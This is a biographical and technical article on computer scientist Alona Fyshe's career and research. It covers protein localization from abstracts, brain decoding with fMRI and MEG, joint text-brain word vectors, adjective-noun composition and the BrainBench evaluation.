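# Alona Fyshe: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Alberta and Amii

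## Career in outline, first degrees at Alberta and work at Google

Alona Fyshe is a Canadian computer scientist who uses machine learning to study how brains and computer models represent the meaning of language. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, lists her as associate professor of computing science and psychology at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. She earned her first two degrees there, where she researched proteins. She then worked at Google, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and taught in Victoria before returning to Alberta.

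| Years | Degree or post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2006* | BSc, computing science | University of Alberta |
| 2007 | MSc, computing science | University of Alberta |
| Between MSc and PhD* | Software engineer | Google |
| 2015* | PhD, machine learning | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2015 to 2018* | Assistant professor | University of Victoria |
| From 2018* | Assistant, later associate professor | University of Alberta |
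| From 2018 | Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Amii, Edmonton |

An asterisk marks a date that comes from a secondary page or from inference. The BSc and PhD years come from ExpertFile, a directory of speakers, and the teaching dates come from the courses Fyshe lists on her web page. The BSc year is uncertain because 2006 leaves very little time before her MSc thesis, *Term Generalization and Synonym Resolution for Biological Abstracts*, dated spring 2007.

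### Words, brains and institutes

Most of Fyshe's later research compares numbers that a program computes from text with measurements of brain activity. The basic representation of text is the word vector, a list of numbers that stands for a word's meaning. Programs usually compute it from how people use the word in a large body of text.

Suppose a program counts how often "fur", "bark" and "engine" appear near other words. In this invented example, it finds 8, 6 and 0 for "dog", 9, 1 and 0 for "cat", and 0, 1 and 9 for "truck". Each set of three numbers is a vector. The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which for counts like these runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (same direction). Dog and cat score 0.86, and dog and truck score 0.07. The one "bark" near "truck" presumably meant tree bark, but a simple count can't separate two meanings that share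 a spelling, which is a weakness of the approach. Vectors used in practice often have hundreds of numbers, derived from millions of sentences.

The brain data come from three instruments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises in a patch of brain a few seconds after the neurons there become active. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but a person reading at normal speed finishes a sentence while the signal is still rising. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of active neurons, and electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Both can follow the response to a single word, millisecond by millisecond, but they are much worse than fMRI at showing where in the brain it came from.

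Brain decoding means predicting what a person is reading, seeing or hearing from a recording of their brain activity. In a typical experiment, researchers record volunteers reading known words and train a model to turn each recording into the vector for the word on the screen. They then test the model on recordings not used in training and check whether the vector it predicts is close to the right word's vector. If it is close more often than expected by chance, the recording holds information about the word. Decoding alone cannot show whether the brain uses that information.

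Fyshe's current posts involve the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Amii, in Edmonton, is one of Canada's three national AI institutes. CIFAR funds research programs and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which researchers hold through one of the three institutes.

### Proteome Analyst

Fyshe started research as an undergraduate, and in the thesis she thanks Duane Szafron, who supervised her MSc, for introducing her to it. Szafron and two other Alberta computing scientists, Paul Lu and Russ Greiner, worked on Proteome Analyst, a web tool for predicting what proteins do. In the University of Alberta's *Refereed Publications* list for bioinformatics, the tool first appears in a workshop paper from August 2003, and Fyshe first appears as an author in July 2004.

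Proteome Analyst is useful because laboratories can determine a protein's sequence far faster than anyone can work out what the protein does. A user gives the tool the sequences of all of an organism's proteins (its proteome), and it predicts each protein's general function, molecular function and subcellular location, the part of the cell where the protein does its main work. In *Proteome Analyst*, Szafron, Lu and colleagues (2004), including Fyshe, presented the tool as the most accurate and most comprehensive predictor of subcellular location then available.

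For each new protein, the tool runs BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences, against Swiss-Prot, a public database in which curators attach notes to proteins. It takes the three closest matches above a threshold, extracts keywords from their notes and passes them to a trained classifier, which picks the label. Copying the label of the single closest match is simpler, but two proteins with very similar sequences occasionally do different jobs, and Fyshe notes that this method gave poorer results on location. The location predictor was older than her part in the project. Zhiyong Lu, Szafron and colleagues had already trained classifiers on the database notes of related proteins in *Predicting Subcellular Localization of Proteins using Machine-Learned Classifiers* (2004).

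Biologists could also use an interactive display to see the basis for the tool's predictions. *Computational and experimental approaches to chart the Escherichia coli cell-envelope-associated proteome*, a review of methods for mapping bacterial proteins, describes this display and a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each keyword as a separate piece of evidence. Fyshe's thesis describes a support vector machine in place of naive Bayes, so the team seems to have used more than one kind of classifier. She also co-wrote a 2006 paper on displaying such evidence.

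By the time of the thesis, the team had used the tool to annotate every known protein in 47 organisms, over 330,000 sequences. In another paper, *PA-GOSUB*, Lu, Szafron and colleagues, including Fyshe, put predictions for more than 107,000 proteins from ten model organisms into a searchable database. The *Proteome Analyst* entry in SciCrunch's registry of research resources listed the tool as out of service in October 2025.

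### Predicting a protein's location from journal abstracts

Proteome Analyst used the curators' keywords but not the research literature behind them. In February 2006, Swiss-Prot held more than 200,000 proteins. About 190,000 of the entries linked to journal abstracts, but only about half recorded a location, partly because the curators worked by hand and could not keep up. In *Term Generalization and Synonym Resolution for Biological Abstracts*, Fyshe and Szafron (2006) tested whether a program could use the abstracts to fill in the missing locations. The Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning, the forerunner of Amii, helped fund the work.

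The thesis of the same title extended that workshop paper. In November 2008, the journal *Bioinformatics* published *Improving Subcellular Localization Prediction using Text Classification and the Gene Ontology*, by Fyshe, Yifeng Liu, Szafron, Greiner and Lu. The method and figures below come from the workshop paper, with additions from the thesis where noted.

Fyshe and Szafron first collected proteins whose location biologists already knew. They took these from Proteome Analyst's set of animal proteins, where a table of phrases converts a curator's wording into a category ("nucleolar", for instance, becomes "nucleus"). They kept only proteins whose location note had four words or fewer, because simple phrase matching is more likely to misclassify proteins with longer notes. For example, it would file a protein attached to the cell's outer membrane by a lipid anchor under the membrane itself,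 though the protein may work on either side of it. This left 7,652 proteins in nine locations, 317 of them with more than one location.

Next they fetched the abstracts that Swiss-Prot cites for each protein. They removed every abstract that appeared more than once, because the same text could otherwise appear in both the training and test data and inflate the score. This left 17,175 abstracts. Two locations, the Golgi apparatus and the plasma membrane, had fewer than 100 abstracts each, so in the workshop paper they made no predictions for these locations and used their proteins only as negative examples. Many of the abstracts probably never mention location. Fyshe and Szafron accepted this because an abstract about a protein's function can still contain words associated with a location.

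Then came the conversion of text into numbers. A program split the abstracts into words, cut off suffixes so that "connected" and "connection" both became "connect", and pooled everything written about one protein into a single bag of words, ignoring word order. It gave each word *w* the weight

f(w) × log(n / D(w)),

where f(w) is the number of times the word occurs in that protein's abstracts, n the number of training documents and D(w) the number of those documents that contain it. A word that occurs in every document gets log 1, which is zero, however often it appears. A word that occurs five times for one protein, but in only one document out of a hundred, gets 5 × log 100, or about 23 with natural logarithms. The outcome is a vector much like those for dog and truck, except that it stands for the literature on a protein.

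The new part of the work was adding biologists' knowledge to these vectors. The Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary with three branches, for molecular functions, parts of the cell and biological processes, and it records how its terms relate to each other. Fyshe and Szafron used it in two ways. One was as a thesaurus, which let the program recognise different wordings of the same idea. In their example, a sentence about a protein's effect on the regulation of osmotic pressure, the plain method yields six word stems. The Gene Ontology lists "regulation of osmotic pressure" as an exact synonym of "osmoregulation", so the program adds "osmoregulation" as a seventh feature. This keeps the phrase that the plain method had split into separate words.

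The second use was generalization. Osmoregulation is a kind of homeostasis, which is a physiological process, which is a biological process. The program adds all three broader terms, bringing the total to ten features. A classifier can then connect a protein described by its osmoregulation with one described by its thermoregulation, even if neither set of abstracts contains the word "homeostasis". A prefix distinguishes the added terms from words that occurred in the text. The program keeps all the original features, so the classifier can give the broader terms little weight where they are useless. The average vector grew from 167 features to 176 with synonyms and 200 with both synonyms and broader terms.

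Fyshe and Szafron trained a separate support vector machine for each location. This kind of classifier finds the boundary with the widest gap between positive and negative examples. Each one gives a yes or no for its own location, so a protein can be assigned to two places. To test the classifiers, they split the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

They scored the classifier with the F-measure, 2pr / (p + r), where p is precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, and r is recall, the share of proteins truly in that location that the classifier finds. When precision and recall differ, the F-measure is lower than their average, so a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.5 gives 0.64 rather than 0.7.

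| Location | Proteins | Words only | With synonyms | With synonyms and broader terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytoplasm | 1,664 | 0.740 | 0.758 | 0.761 |
| Endoplasmic reticulum | 310 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.786 |
| Outside the cell | 2,704 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Lysosome | 129 | 0.746 | 0.787 | 0.820 |
| Mitochondrion | 559 | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.852 |
| Nucleus | 2,445 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.887 |
| Peroxisome | 108 | 0.790 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
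| Average | | 0.815 | 0.832 | 0.845 |

The average gain of 0.030 was modest, as Fyshe and Szafron said, and very uneven. The peroxisome and the lysosome, the two locations with the fewest proteins, gained 0.078 and 0.074, while the score for the nucleus hardly changed. A likely reason is that thousands of training examples cover most of the ways of phrasing something, and a hundred do not. The cytoplasm fits this explanation less well, since it has many proteins but gained 0.021. Scores for the small categories are also the least reliable. A tenth of the lysosome set is about 13 proteins, and the lysosome score varied a good deal from one test part to the next, although its improvement was still statistically significant.

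Synonyms also seem to help only above some minimum amount of data, as Fyshe conjectured in the thesis, which put the Golgi apparatus and its 41 proteins back in. The Golgi's score was 0.500 without synonyms and slightly, though not significantly, lower with them. With the Golgi included, synonyms raised the average over eight locations from 0.774 to 0.803, so leaving it out had made the overall accuracy look better but barely changed the gain.

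Fyshe and Szafron's classifiers outperformed a rival group's text-only classifiers, whose F-measures ranged from 0.449 to 0.851, in all seven locations. The two groups used different data, so the comparison is loose. Much of the lead may also not have come from the Gene Ontology, since Fyshe and Szafron's classifiers never scored below 0.740 even without it.

The more basic limit is that a protein nobody has studied has no abstracts. *A Review for Artificial Intelligence Based Protein Subcellular Localization* raises the same objection to all methods that draw on recorded knowledge, and as a source it prefers the Gene Ontology terms that curators have attached to a protein to abstracts. Fyshe and Szafron were working on feeding the text classifiers' output into Proteome Analyst, alongside the evidence from related proteins, and never argued that text alone was the best route.

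### Google and the years away

Fyshe worked at Google as a software engineer. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute describes the work as machine learning for better online shopping, and Edify (2020), an Edmonton magazine, places it in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon is also in Pittsburgh, so the location does not help to date the job. The exact years are unsettled, but Fyshe lists the job after her MSc and before her PhD, which would fit the gap in her publication list between the 2008 journal paper and 2012.

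Edify also says Fyshe came home after 11 years "abroad", though she spent about three of those years in Canada, teaching in British Columbia. The figure matches the time from her spring 2007 thesis to fall 2018, when she first taught a graduate course on machine learning and the brain that she continued to teach at Alberta. It most likely counts all her years away from Edmonton, including those in Victoria.

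## Doctoral research with Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon

Fyshe switched from studying proteins to studying the brain in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department, where Tom Mitchell supervised her doctorate. Mitchell founded the department in 2006, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and Stevens Institute of Technology's *Dr. Tom M. Mitchell* describes it as the first in the world. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) lists her thesis, *Corpora and Cognition: The Semantic Composition of Adjectives and Nouns in the Human Brain*, under 2015. Corpora are large collections of text, and semantic composition is how word meanings combine into the meaning of a phrase or sentence.

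During her PhD, Fyshe held a fellowship from the Multimodal Neuroimaging Training Program, which the US National Institutes of Health funded. "Multimodal" means using more than one kind of brain recording, and her work used both fMRI and MEG. Nine of the ten papers she lists from 2012 to 2015 are about language, the brain or both. The tenth describes FRED, a program for simulating epidemics.

### Mitchell's group

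Mitchell was decoding fMRI recordings well before Fyshe's first papers with the group. In *Using Machine Learning and Cognitive Modeling to Understand the fMRI-Measured Brain Activation* (2005), Mitchell and Just reported that they could tell with good accuracy which of several categories, such as tools or buildings, a person was thinking about.

In a 2015 lecture, Mitchell said that classifiers separating tool words from building words scored in the high 90s for some volunteers and lower for others, largely in line with how much each person's head moved in the scanner. He said the classifiers did about as well on people whose recordings were not used in training, which is strong evidence that different brains respond to common nouns in similar ways.

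Mitchell did not consider a catalogue of patterns for a couple of hundred words a theory, because it could not predict the pattern for a new word. The group therefore built a model, published in *Science* in 2008, that predicted the fMRI pattern for any noun. It represented each noun by how often it occurs with each of 25 verbs. "Celery", for example, scored 0.84 for "eat" and 0.35 for "taste". To predict the activity at each of some 20,000 places in the brain, the model multiplied the 25 scores by 25 learned weights and added up the results. After training on 58 nouns, it could match two new recordings to two new nouns 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the brain builds its patterns from shared parts, because training on 58 nouns would not help with a 59th if every word had an unrelated pattern. Mitchell did not believe, however, that thought has 25 dimensions,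 one per verb.

Four colleagues from these years appear repeatedly on Fyshe's papers. One of them, Gustavo Sudre, was another doctoral student who used MEG to track when information about a word's meaning appears in brain activity. He trained roughly a million classifiers, each on 100 milliseconds of recording from one of about 70 brain regions, to predict the answers to questions such as "would you eat it?" about the word on the screen. At 100 milliseconds after the word appeared, they could detect its number of letters but nothing about its meaning. The first semantic feature, whether the thing is hairy, was detectable at 200 milliseconds, and others followed until about 450. Fyshe co-wrote the related 2012 journal paper.

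Fyshe also co-authored a study led by Leila Wehbe, who finished her PhD the same year, 2015. Volunteers read a chapter of Harry Potter in the scanner, one word every half second. About 75% of the time, Wehbe's model correctly identified which of two new passages a person was reading.

Partha Talukdar and Brian Murphy worked with Fyshe on the text side of her research. In *Documents and Dependencies* (2013), Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues combined two kinds of word statistics that earlier researchers had mostly used separately: the documents in which a word occurs, and its grammatical relations to other words. In "he booked a ticket", for example, "ticket" is the object of "booked". Both studies described below used vectors from this work. Murphy had moved to Queen's University Belfast by 2014. Talukdar was at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore by the time Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues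 published *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space* (2015).

### The 2 vs. 2 test

The group's usual measure of success was the 2 vs. 2 test. Researchers hold back the recordings for two words, train a model on the rest and have it predict a word vector from each held-back recording. Call the true vectors s₁ and s₂, the predictions p₁ and p₂, and the distance between two vectors d. The model passes if

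d(s₁, p₁) + d(s₂, p₂) < d(s₁, p₂) + d(s₂, p₁),

that is, if the predictions lie closer to the true vectors when paired correctly than when swapped. In an invented example, a volunteer reads "dog" and then "hammer", and the distances come out as follows.

| | Distance to true "dog" | Distance to true "hammer" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the "dog" recording | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Prediction from the "hammer" recording | 0.6 | 0.7 |

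The distances for the correct pairing add up to 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 and those for the swapped pairing to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the model passes. The "hammer" prediction would be wrong on its own because it is closer to "dog". Adding the distances lets the stronger prediction make up for the weaker one, which makes the test good at detecting weak signals.

A score of 79% can also sound more impressive than it is, because the model only has to choose between two pairings, which is much easier than naming the word a person is reading. The score also depends on which words are paired, since "hammer" is much easier to tell from "dog" than from "screwdriver".

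### A joint model of text and brain data

Vectors computed from text mix up the senses of words like "bark" and pick up noise from spam pages and badly parsed sentences. Brain recordings are also noisy, but from different sources, such as head movement and interference in the recording room. In *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning* (2014), Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues reasoned that the two sets of errors would be largely unrelated, so each source of data could make up for the other's weaknesses. Their method, joint non-negative sparse embedding (JNNSE), extends NNSE, a text-only algorithm that Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell published in 2012.

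The text data form a matrix X with a row for each of about 17,000 nouns. Each row holds 2,000 numbers, compressed from the noun's statistics in a 16-billion-word collection of web pages. The brain data form a matrix Y with only 60 rows, one for each noun that volunteers had read in the scanner. Each model used recordings from one of 18 volunteers, nine recorded with fMRI and nine with MEG. An fMRI row has about 20,000 numbers and a MEG row 45,900 (306 sensors at 150 points in time).

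From these the algorithm works out three new matrices. A contains the new word vectors, one row per noun. D⁽ᶜ⁾ translates a word vector into text statistics, and D⁽ᵇ⁾ translates it into brain activity. The algorithm looks for the matrices that make this total as small as possible:

Σ ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD⁽ᶜ⁾‖² (over all 17,000 nouns) + Σ ‖Yᵢ − AᵢD⁽ᵇ⁾‖² (over the 60 nouns) + λ‖A‖₁

In the text term, AᵢD⁽ᶜ⁾ is the model's reconstruction of noun i's text statistics, and the term adds up the squared errors. The brain term does the same for the recordings, starting from the same row Aᵢ. A single vector for "hammer" therefore has to account for both how people write about hammers and how one person's brain responded to the word. The last term is a penalty that pushes most entries in A to exactly zero, which is what "sparse" means here. ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries, and λ, which Fyshe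 and colleagues set to 0.025, sets the penalty's weight.

The method also requires that no entry of A be negative and that no row of D⁽ᶜ⁾ or D⁽ᵇ⁾ be longer than 1. Without the limit on length, the algorithm could make the penalty negligible by making A very small and the other two matrices very large.

Sparse, non-negative vectors are easier for people to read. In the text-only version, "chair" shares one of its strongest dimensions with "seating" and "couches", another with "futon" and "mattress", and a third with "supervisor" and "coordinator". The furniture and the person in charge therefore get separate dimensions, whereas the simple counts for "bark" could not separate its meanings.

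The brain recordings for 60 nouns can also affect the vectors of the other 17,000 or so, because all nouns share D⁽ᶜ⁾. If the brain data shift the vector for "hammer", D⁽ᶜ⁾ has to change to keep reconstructing the word's text statistics, which also shifts the vectors of words with similar statistics. Fyshe and colleagues added 11 fixed features, such as word length, to help explain the recordings and keep the look of the stimulus from being encoded as part of its meaning.

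They then compared the new vectors with people's judgements. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated each of the 60 nouns from 1 to 5 on 218 questions such as "Is it alive?" and "Can it bend?". If two nouns get similar ratings, their vectors should be close together. Distances between the compressed text vectors used as the model's input had a correlation of 0.43 with distances between the ratings. The joint models did better than both these vectors and text-only NNSE, whether they used fMRI or MEG data.

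Fyshe and colleagues next tested word prediction, always on people whose recordings had not gone into the vectors. With 150 random pairs of nouns and fMRI recordings, vectors from the joint fMRI model scored on average 6% higher on the 2 vs. 2 test than the best text-only NNSE vectors. Vectors that included MEG data did equally well on fMRI recordings, which is striking because the two instruments measure very different effects of neural activity and the two groups of volunteers did not overlap. The joint model also led, by 7%, when the vectors were built with recordings for 30 of the nouns and tested on the other 30.

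Finally, they reversed the task by hiding the text statistics of 30 nouns and using the model to predict them from brain data. They then ranked the 30 true rows of statistics by distance from each prediction. (The paper's text says this experiment used fMRI, but its results table says MEG.) The best mean rank accuracy was 67.37, compared with 62.37 for vectors built from brain data alone. On the usual definition, where chance is 50, a score of 67 puts the right noun about tenth or eleventh out of 30, which is well above chance but not very precise.

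### The dispute over what text leaves out

Fyshe and colleagues concluded that brain recordings contain semantic information missing from vectors based on text alone. They acknowledged that this conflicted with earlier work by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy (2013), *Limiting factors for mapping corpus-based semantic representations to brain activity*. According to Fyshe and colleagues, Bullinaria and Levy had found that text-based vectors contain all the semantic information needed to predict brain activation.

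The 2014 results support a narrower claim, that these particular text vectors lacked something. Some of the gain may not have come from new information. Text-only NNSE got worse as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 1,000, which Fyshe and colleagues attributed partly to overfitting, and brain data may have helped by constraining the extra dimensions. That would also explain why words without recordings improved. The volunteers also saw a line drawing with every noun, which showed them which sense of the word was meant, and the text vectors had no such help. The agreement with the Mechanical Turk ratings is harder to explain away, since the raters were never in a scanner, although 60 concrete nouns are a small part of any vocabulary.

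Later language models weaken the broad version of the claim. The 2014 vectors gave each noun one fixed list of numbers derived from counts. Current models learn from far more text and compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so the chair of a committee and the chair at a table now get different vectors. At least some of the information the older vectors lacked was therefore in the text, but the counting methods failed to extract it. Fyshe and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that either the data or the algorithms might need improvement. To learn whether brain data hold anything that text lacks, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with vectors from a current model.

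### Adjectives and nouns in the brain

JNNSE dealt with single nouns, but the thesis was about how the brain combines words. Fyshe used MEG to study this in people reading two-word phrases. Fyshe, Sudre and colleagues (2016) described the experiment in *The Semantics of Adjective Noun Phrases in the Human Brain*, a bioRxiv preprint. The journal *Human Brain Mapping* published it in July 2019 as *The Lexical Semantics of Adjective–noun Phrases in the Human Brain*. The details below come from the April 2019 revision of the preprint.

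Nine people read 30 phrases, such as "tasty tomato" and "gentle bear", 20 times each. Each word stayed on the screen for half a second. The noun appeared 800 milliseconds after the phrase began, and the next phrase began after three seconds. To keep the readers alert, Fyshe and colleagues showed two adjectives in a row in one trial in ten and had the readers press a button when they noticed. The researchers left those trials out and averaged the 20 recordings of each phrase.

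They then slid a 90-millisecond window along the recording and trained a separate model at each position to predict the 100 numbers in a word's vector. Each window contained 5,508 readings (306 sensors at 18 points in time), and they held back two phrases, leaving only 28 to train on. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, because otherwise infinitely many sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly.

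Thirty phrases make 435 possible pairs for the 2 vs. 2 test, but Fyshe and colleagues used only the 111 in which the two phrases share a word, because adjectives and nouns went together in a predictable way. "Rotten", for example, only came before "tomato" or "carrot". A model distinguishing "rotten tomato" from "gentle dog" by the adjective could therefore choose correctly just by detecting that the reader was thinking about food, even if the recording contained no trace of the adjective. That would not work for "rotten tomato" and "big tomato", since both name a food. Each of the six nouns occurred in five phrases, which gives 60 pairs with the same noun for testing the adjective. The other 51 pairs share their first word and test the noun.

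The adjective was detectable for much longer than it was visible. Accuracy first fell below the threshold for significance at about 1,100 milliseconds, 300 milliseconds after the noun appeared. It rose above the threshold again several times, the last time at 1,955 milliseconds, more than half a second after the last word had left the screen. The noun was detectable continuously for 740 milliseconds, and not at all after 1,645. Accuracy for the noun first peaked about 90 milliseconds after it appeared. Sudre's classifiers had detected no meaning that early, so this peak probably reflects what the word looked like.

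While people were reading the adjective, nearly every region of the brain carried information about it. Between 1,545 and 1,635 milliseconds, accuracy was highest in the left fusiform (0.67) and the precuneus and inferior temporal regions (both 0.66). Between 1,925 and 1,955 milliseconds, only two regions in the left frontal lobe remained above chance. Both had an accuracy of 0.60, or about 36 correct pairs out of 60, where guessing would give 30. One of these regions is part of Broca's area, which researchers have long linked to combining words.

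These scores cannot show whether the brain represents the adjective in the same way throughout, so Fyshe and colleagues used temporal generalization, training a decoder at one moment and testing it at another. If a decoder trained at 300 milliseconds still works at 2,000, the two patterns of activity must be alike. If each moment can be decoded, but only by a decoder trained on that moment, the information is still there in a different form.

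The first finding was that the adjective's representation changes while people read the noun. A decoder trained on recordings from the noun period could recover the adjective then, but one trained on recordings from the adjective period could not. In places the scores fell significantly below 50%, as if the pattern had been reversed. Reversing the sign of every MEG reading turns each cosine distance d into 2 − d, which flips the result of every 2 vs. 2 test, so an accuracy of 30% becomes 70%. Fyshe and colleagues hypothesized that the reversed pattern might hold a word in memory while the reader processes the next one. The hypothesis calls for caution because the accuracies rose and fell with each reader's alpha waves, a brain rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles per second, and such rhythms can distort comparisons between different times.

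The second finding was that the adjective's original representation returns. Decoders trained on recordings from more than two seconds after the start of a phrase also worked on recordings from when the adjective was on the screen. There was no such return for the noun. Fyshe and colleagues suggested that the finished phrase may resemble the adjective on its own because most of the adjectives they chose mean much the same with any of the nouns. "Rotten", for example, means spoiled whether it describes a tomato or a carrot.

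The effect could also be a by-product of the task. Readers watching for two adjectives in a row may have recalled the first word to check it. Fyshe and colleagues pointed out that readers could have done the task by looking only at the second word, but there is no evidence that they did. Readers are less likely to have been recalling how the adjective looked, because its length was no longer decodable after 700 milliseconds. The experiment also had no condition in which people read two words without combining them, so its results cannot show that the effect comes from composition. Perhaps for this reason, the abstract of the journal version uses the term "lexical semantics", the meanings of individual words, where the preprint referred to semantic composition.

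Nine readers are a small sample. Averaging 20 repetitions gives a clean recording for each person, and the statistical tests, which corrected for the many time windows, make it unlikely that the main effects are noise. But the tests used an average over all nine people, so a few readers with strong effects could make the result significant even if others had none. The range of phrases was also narrow, with only six nouns, which the group chose because MEG could already decode them well. Later researchers studied such phrases with other designs. *Neural representation of words within phrases* used MEG to study people planning to say phrases like "blue cup". Law, Lambon Ralph and Hauk (2026), in *A common framework for semantic memory and semantic composition*, recorded both MEG and EEG from readers and pre-registered their study, which leaves less room to choose an analysis after seeing the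 data.

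## Assistant professor at the University of Victoria

Fyshe's first faculty post was in the University of Victoria's Department of Computer Science. Neither Fyshe nor Amii gives exact dates, but her courses there ran from fall 2015 to spring 2018, and a paper from June 2018 still lists her Victoria address. In March 2019, after her move to Alberta, she was still supervising a master's student at Victoria.

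Fyshe taught an introductory course called The Practice of Computer Science, data mining and, in summer 2017, natural language processing. In University Affairs' *Surviving your first year on the tenure track*, she recalled writing code live in front of 160 students, hitting a bug and finding it just as the class ended. She found it helpful to think of the years before tenure as a "seven-year post doc" and not to put off enjoyable things until she had tenure. She left Victoria after about three years.

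Haoyan Xu, Dhanush Dharmaretnam and Maryam Honari-Jahromi were each first author of one of the studies below. Fyshe also did work in these years that involved no brain data. She, Honari-Jahromi, Sophia Chan, Benjamin Benetti and Aazim Lakhani tied for second place in a 2017 contest to identify writers' native languages. Fyshe and Cole Peterson published a method of searching for pairs of poetic texts that a letter-substitution code turns into each other. The paper's title, *Poet Admits // Mute Cypher*, is an example: replacing p with m, o with u, e with t and so on turns the first half into the second.

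### The CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar award

In 2016, CIFAR named Fyshe one of its first 18 Azrieli Global Scholars. The award is open to researchers anywhere in the world who have a PhD, are within five years of their first full-time academic appointment and work on a theme of one of CIFAR's research programs. Scholars receive 100,000 Canadian dollars and a two-year appointment that begins on September 1, according to the University of Guelph's *CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars Program*. *Global Scholar Awards for New Investigators*, a notice to neuroscientists, adds that the money is unrestricted and that the programs hold small, workshop-style meetings. Scholars also receive leadership training. Reisz (2016) reported in *Global scholars recruited by Canadian institute* that senior fellows give them feedback on their research.

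CIFAR's *Introducing the Future of Research* (2016) lists Fyshe under the Brain, Mind & Consciousness program. The two scholars who joined Learning in Machines and Brains, where she is now a fellow, were Graham Taylor of Guelph and Joel Zylberberg, then in Colorado. The award did not guarantee a longer stay at CIFAR. According to YFile, York University's news site, Zylberberg was one of only four scholars whom CIFAR promoted to associate fellow. The clearest link between Fyshe's award and her later program is a 2020 paper that she and Xu wrote with Zylberberg about image-recognition networks that mimic the brain.

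### BrainBench

Researchers usually test word vectors against people's ratings of how similar or related two words are. In *BrainBench* (2016), Xu, Murphy and Fyshe argued for brain recordings as another test, because each recording captures one person's representation of a meaning. However, few researchers outside neuroscience used such recordings, and the standard analysis took hours. The BrainBench web service made the test quick.

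It used the same fMRI and MEG recordings of 60 nouns as the joint model of text and brain data. Xu and colleagues first subtracted the part of each reading that they could predict from the look of the word and drawing. They then kept the readings that were most consistent each time a volunteer saw the same word (the top 3% for fMRI and 13% for MEG) and averaged the repetitions.

A word vector and a brain recording have different numbers of entries, with different meanings, so researchers can't compare them directly. In earlier studies, they trained a model to translate one into the other. BrainBench instead compares patterns of similarity. It calculates how strongly each noun's word vector correlates with the vectors of the other nouns, and does the same with the recordings. In this invented example, each row shows how similar "dog" or "hammer" is to four other nouns.

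| | Cat | Horse | Saw | Chisel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" in the word vectors | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "Dog" in the brain | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Hammer" in the word vectors | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "Hammer" in the brain | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The brain similarities are weaker, but they rise and fall in much the same way. The two "dog" rows have a correlation of 0.90 and the two "hammer" rows 0.89, for a sum of about 1.8. Swapping the brain rows gives a sum of about −1.7, so the vectors pass this 2 vs. 2 test. In the real test, each row has 58 entries, one for every noun except the two under test. Xu and colleagues left those two out because every noun correlates perfectly with itself, which would reveal which rows match. They tested each set of vectors on all 1,770 possible pairs of nouns for each volunteer.

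They compared six sets of vectors that other researchers had already made.

| Vectors | Made from | Numbers per word | Result on brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Network predicting the words around a given word in Google News | 300 | Good |
| GloVe | Word counts from Wikipedia and news text | 300 | Good |
| Cross-lingual | German and English vectors in one shared space | 512 | Good, and the best on MEG |
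| RNN | Network predicting the next word in broadcast news | 640 | Weaker |
| Global | Network combining nearby words with wider context, on Wikipedia | 50 | Weaker |
| Non-distributional | Hand-built resources such as the dictionary-like database WordNet | 171,839 | Poor on both fMRI and MEG |

Xu and colleagues declined to name a best method because the vectors came from different texts as well as different algorithms. They were more interested in whether brain data ranked the vectors the same way human ratings do. The fMRI pattern closely resembled the one for MEN, a set of ratings for 3,000 word pairs, but the MEG pattern matched none of the four rating sets they tried. Six sets of vectors are too few to draw strong conclusions from either result. fMRI and MEG may have disagreed because they measure different things, or just because the data, from nine volunteers each, were noisy. The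 disagreement means that a good BrainBench score depended partly on which scanner was used.

The test also favoured vectors that handle concrete nouns well, regardless of how well they handle other words. Dharmaretnam (2018) addressed this with a second version in *A Study of Semantics Across Different Representations of Language*, a master's thesis that Fyshe supervised. The new version added fMRI and EEG recordings from Italian experiments, included abstract nouns and raised the number of concepts from 60 to 190.

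Language models built on the transformer, a network design from 2017, have since replaced such fixed vectors for most purposes. These models take the surrounding text into account, so researchers can compare them with the brain activity of people reading or hearing whole stories, which they could not do with a list of 60 isolated nouns.

### Meaning in image-recognition networks

BrainBench compares only patterns of similarity, so it works with anything that yields a set of numbers for each noun. In *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information*, Dharmaretnam and Fyshe (2018) replaced the brain data with data from convolutional neural networks, which were then the standard programs for recognising objects in pictures. These networks process an image through a series of layers. The early layers detect edges and simple shapes, later ones combine these into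 more complex features, and the last one assigns a label.

Dharmaretnam and Fyshe tested three networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures. They used five pictures of each of the 166 ImageNet concepts that appeared in all four of their sets of word vectors. At each layer they tested, they checked whether concepts with similar word vectors also produced similar activity.

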